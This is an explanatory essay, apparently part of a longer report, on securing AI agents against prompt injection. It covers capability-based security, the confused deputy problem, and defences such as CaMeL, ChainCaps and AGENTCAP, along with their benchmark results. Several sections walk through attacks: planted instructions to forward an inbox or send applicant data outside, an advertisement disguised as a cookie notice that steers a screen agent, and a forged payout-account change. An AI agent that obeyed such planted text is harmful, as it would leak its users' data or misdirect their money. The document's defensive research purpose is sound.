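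The owner can narrow the channel by allowing only fixed fields. A field with k permitted values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a choice among 16 expense categories carries at most 4 bits, too few for an instruction in plain language. The attacker can still choose a false value, so the paying agent should compare each invoice total with the company's own order.

Private data can pass through the channel in the other direction. In the system by Schneider and colleagues, a new session starts at the Public level unless someone supplies the sensitivity of its input. If one session summarises a Confidential file and another session with web access receives the summary without a label, the second session's control set would permit it to send the summary out, so the label has to be passed on with the data.

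Someone also has to check what a group of agents can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining, before deployment, how the permissions of a company's agents could combine. Shi and colleagues instead applied one Progent policy to a system of a coordinator and six specialist agents, and stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had worked without it. A shared policy is simpler when all the agents work for one user. Agents that serve different users need separate limits as well, or one user's agent could gain access meant for another user.

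## Capability-based security

Scopes and argument checks restrict a login that the agent keeps for the whole session. Capability-based security replaces that login with a set of references called capabilities. Each capability names one resource and grants a particular right over it, such as reading `budget.txt`. Capabilities must be unforgeable, so that a program can't create one for itself by guessing a file's name.

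The usual alternative to capabilities is ambient authority, under which a program may use anything its user may. For example, when a shell running under the owner's account names a file, the operating system checks only whether the owner may open it.

### From capability lists to the confused deputy

*Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first such systems, traces the term "capability" to a 1966 design by Dennis and Van Horn of MIT. In their operating system, every running program has a list of capabilities. Each points to an object, such as a region of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it. The program refers to a capability by its position in the list, so it cannot request an object that isn't on the list. The first computer to use the design, a PDP-1 at MIT, kept the list in memory that programs could not read or change.

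A program can start a second program, which begins with an empty list, and copy entries into it. Two operations from this design matter for agents:

- **Attenuation** means passing on a weaker version of a capability. A program that can read and write a file can give its child the right to read it and nothing more.
- **Revocation** means taking a capability back. In the 1966 design, the parent deletes the entry from the child's list.

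*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) uses an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, to explain why a capability-based system might be necessary. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so it had permission to write to that directory. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

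The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the user, but it could not specify which to use for each file. Hardy explains that checking file names would not have solved this. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in the system directory, because some users had a legitimate reason to write there, and refusing only the billing file would not have protected any other sensitive file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

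In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output file instead of typing its name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

### Why an agent with standing logins is a confused deputy

An agent that pays invoices takes the account number from a supplier's email but pays with the company's payment key, so a false account number could send the company's money to an attacker. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* demonstrates this kind of risk on a mock payment system. The researcher gave LangChain a fixed model output requesting that a merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's. LangChain made the change because it checked only that the tool existed and that the arguments had the right form.

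If the agent can pay only through references to accounts the company has approved, it can't use an account number from an email to make a payment, because the number carries no authority.

However, capabilities help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which file was for statistics and which was for the user, and only lacked a way to express it. A language model can't reliably tell whose wishes it is carrying out, so an attacker may persuade it to use the wrong one of the references it holds, for example to pay one approved supplier instead of another.

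### The attack surface of an agent that holds references

The owner can still compute a closure, but it now starts from the references. Let A be the abilities of the agent's tools, as before, and A_R the abilities that its references R actually supply. Since A_R ⊆ A,

cl(A_R) ⊆ cl(A).

In the example assistant, the shell made all three forbidden outcomes possible. Suppose the owner wanted the shell only to turn a report into a PDF. The table shows what happens if the assistant has its calendar reader, its file reader and one of the following, assuming data still can't leave through the chat window.

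| Added to the assistant | New abilities | Forbidden outcomes in the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Shell under the owner's account | Runs any code, and so also sends data and writes to memory | Leak, lasting influence, code execution |
| Reference for converting `report.md` into `report.pdf` | Replaces one PDF | None |
| References for editing `convert.py` and for running it | Runs any code, within the limits on that script | Code execution, and the other two unless a sandbox prevents them |

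The second row is correct only if the converter does nothing else. If it downloads images from addresses in the report, for instance, the owner has to check whether planted text can affect those addresses.

Narrow references can combine just as tools can. In the third row, each reference covers a single file, but together they let the agent write a program and run it.

#### References that expire

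In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built PORTICO, a system that gives coding agents temporary references. In the main example, an agent must add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with references to one source file, its test file and the command that runs the test. It then finds that a second file needs changing and requests access. The written contract for the task lists that file as available on request, so PORTICO issues references for reading and editing it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO revokes those references. Throughout the task, PORTICO refuses access to an unrelated note because the contract doesn't mention it.

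In the tests, agents tried ten times to reuse a reference after the part of the task it was granted for had ended. PORTICO refused all ten, while a comparison system that made the same grants but never revoked them allowed all ten. These were controlled tests of the mechanism, so they don't show how often an attacker would benefit from an old reference.

An owner computing the closure for such a system should include every reference the agent could obtain by asking, because planted text can prompt the request. PORTICO limits these references to those the contract lists. The owner also needs to consider that revocation doesn't erase what the agent has already read, so the agent can still send out a secret through another tool after losing access to the file that contained it. Finally, running tests executes the code under test, so an agent that can edit that code and run the tests can run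 any program the sandbox permits.

#### References for a single call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) issues a separate capability for each tool call. In its banking example, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. To get it, the agent must state a permitted purpose, such as paying a bill, and already hold a capability for checking the balance. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. The stated purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it, but the check on the recipient doesn't depend on the model.

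An agent can pass a capability to a sub-agent only in attenuated form. If a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls left, e the expiry time and d the number of further times it may be passed on, the sub-agent's version must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

Capabilities passed on this way add nothing to the closure.

On AgentDojo, the system reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to 0% with GPT-5.4. It also lowered the task completion rate in the absence of attacks, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it.

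### ChainCaps: limits that travel with the data

An agent with a narrow reference for reading a salary file and another for sending email can leak the salaries by using both. ChainCaps, a program by Jiang and colleagues that runs between an agent and its MCP servers, addresses this by attaching a budget to each piece of data. The budget is the set of sinks the data may still reach, which can be as specific as one web address or one folder.

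Despite the program's name, a budget isn't a capability in the sense used here, because holding the data doesn't entitle the agent to do anything. *DelegateGuard* (2026) explains how data labels and capabilities complement each other. Labels restrict where data moves, while capabilities also record who holds a right, for what purpose, and whether the right is still valid.

When a tool t produces an output y from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the output's budget is

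B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's own label allows for its output. An intersection can't contain anything that one of its parts lacks, so combining data never adds a permitted sink.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file, fetches public industry data, summarises both and tries to email the summary to an outside mailing list. The summarising tool's label allows all three uses in the table.

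| Data | Show to the user | Save in the reports folder | Email outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | No |

The email requires a permission that the summary lacks, so ChainCaps blocks the email. The user can still read the summary. If the owner wants to send it, a signed token can authorise that one message.

ChainCaps can't track which words in the model's context influenced a new sentence, so it keeps one budget for the whole context and applies it to everything the model writes afterwards. For example, once an agent has read a salary file, it can't email outsiders, even to send a thank-you note. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced wrongly blocked work from 45% to 20% in a set of difficult but harmless cases.

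#### Results and limits

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks, with three runs of each. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the ordinary tasks. The attacks focused on combinations of tools, so the success rates without ChainCaps are a poor guide to everyday use.

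These results depend on accurate labels, which ChainCaps reads from manifests. With the naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and let agents finish half of the ordinary tasks. With manifests written with a checklist, it blocked 90.9% and interfered with no ordinary tasks, so much of the gap seems avoidable.

ChainCaps also depends on its proxy observing the data flow. If an agent writes a script that reads the salary file and uploads it, the proxy detects the command but not the data passing through it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved scripts, shell commands or indirect injection. An unrestricted shell therefore still needs a sandbox, whatever budgets the owner sets. A server that conceals its behavior can also defeat ChainCaps.

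### CaMeL: a plan made before reading anything

ChainCaps lets planted text influence the agent's next call and then checks where the data would go. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, which also prevents the text from choosing the call. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on his 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but not what the tools return, while a second model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

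Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both his address and the document's name. The planning model writes a short program, which in simplified form could look like this:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_reader("Document Bob wants", notes)
document = read_file(name)
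send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

`ask_reader` calls the second model. If someone has planted an instruction to forward the whole inbox in the notes, the program won't forward it, because it has no step for doing so and the planning model never reads the notes.

The planted text could still make the second model return the attacker's address as Bob's, which was the flaw in the original two-model proposal. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The tag on `address` shows that it came from the notes. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags. The policy for `send_email` could allow known addresses and ask the user about any other.

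CaMeL removes the closure's pessimistic first rule, that reading an attacker's text lets the attacker choose the agent's next calls. The attacker can only supply false values to calls already in the plan. For a given task, the owner can therefore analyse the calls in the plan instead of the whole inventory.

In 2025, CaMeL's developers reported that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on this benchmark than three simpler defences and reduced task completion comparatively little. The developers had to add descriptions of what each tool returns because the planning model writes code to handle results it never sees.

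#### Several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found in October 2026 that protecting every agent in a team with CaMeL doesn't protect the team. They built one agent that reads a database of job applicants, another that sends messages, and a coordinator. The user asked the team to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

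Each agent followed its own plan exactly. The coordinator's plan inserted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its message to the sending agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email to its plan.

The remedy is to pass instructions and data separately. If an instruction to another agent depends on a tool's output, the interpreter rejects it. The receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the two designs on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model.

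| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Instructions and data separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newest models resist nearly all the attacks in this collection without added defenses, so these attacks no longer reveal much about them. The case for using CaMeL with such models depends on stronger attacks, which already exist. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

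CaMeL reduces task completion more than the 2025 results suggested, at least for teams of agents. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. The loss may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

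#### Checking the plan in advance

A plan written as code can also be checked before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a diagram of possible steps and uses a standard verification program to test it against rules about the whole sequence. A rule could require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from a company's network. If the plan lacks the approval step, the planning model receives the failing sequence and can correct the plan before any tool runs. CaMeL still checks values known only at runtime.

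### Permitted actions that still do harm

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan. It doesn't guarantee that the steps in the plan are harmless.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it writes branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice that the agent should close. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The agent followed its plan, clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. A policy on arguments is hard to apply because a click is only a pair of screen coordinates. The researchers also tested two additional checks, one against the page's underlying code and one by a second model, and each failed against some versions of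 the attack.

The isolated agents were also less capable. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unaided, they completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

A refused tool call can still leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an example system, in which tags stop every attempt to send private notes, is secure however the untrusted model behaves. The proof no longer holds if the attacker can see the arguments of refused calls, since these may contain text from the notes. Seeing only which tool the system refused is harmless. An owner who sends error logs to an outside service should therefore remove the arguments of refused calls first.

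Some of the attacks that got past AgentCap with GPT-4o were meant only to make the agent give a misleading answer, which involves no tool call. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't check, or used a field that no one had labelled as untrusted. The published banking policy, for example, checks the recipient of a payment but not the amount, so a false invoice could still lead the agent to overpay a genuine supplier.

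### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which recipients are trusted, which fields outsiders can write and where each file may go. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must write and maintain these rules. Willison, who welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that doesn't rely on more AI, is nervous about this requirement. He says that after two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's system for cloud permissions.

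Experts also make mistakes when writing policies. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before use. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the program found that two rules conflicted, so no agent could delete a customer. This error only blocked legitimate work, but a missing restriction would leave a path open to attack.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that AgentCap and Progent stopped about the same share of attacks on GPT-4o, but under attack the agent completed 74.9% of its tasks with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent. Part of the difference reflects the preparation that went into AgentCap's rules. People wrote them in advance using the benchmark's own task descriptions, which the owner of a general assistant wouldn't have, whereas a model wrote Progent's rules during each task.

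### Why most connectors still use broad tokens

A connector's publisher doesn't know which file or recipient a future task will involve, so it requests a login that covers all of them. The service would have to issue narrower references, or someone would have to run a program that issues them on its behalf. The standards don't yet require either. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, citing the November 2025 version of MCP, write that its authorisation rules cover access to a server and the check that a token is meant for it, but don't standardise checks on a call's purpose, the origin of its arguments or forbidden combinations.

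Macaroons, which Google researchers and others introduced in 2014, are tokens that a holder can attenuate by adding restrictions before passing them on. They help only if the receiving service accepts them.

An owner can keep the broad token away from the agent. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a program that holds the credential and uses it on the agent's behalf, within set limits. The model never receives the credential, so it can't be tricked into revealing it. AgentCap's gateway also sits between the agent and ordinary MCP servers.

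Even if the agent holds only narrow references, a connector that holds a broad token can use all of it. An owner should therefore record, for each connector, both what the agent's references reach and what the connector's own token reaches. A stranger who can only plant text is limited to what the references reach, while a dishonest publisher, or anyone who breaks into the publisher's server, can reach everything the token allows.
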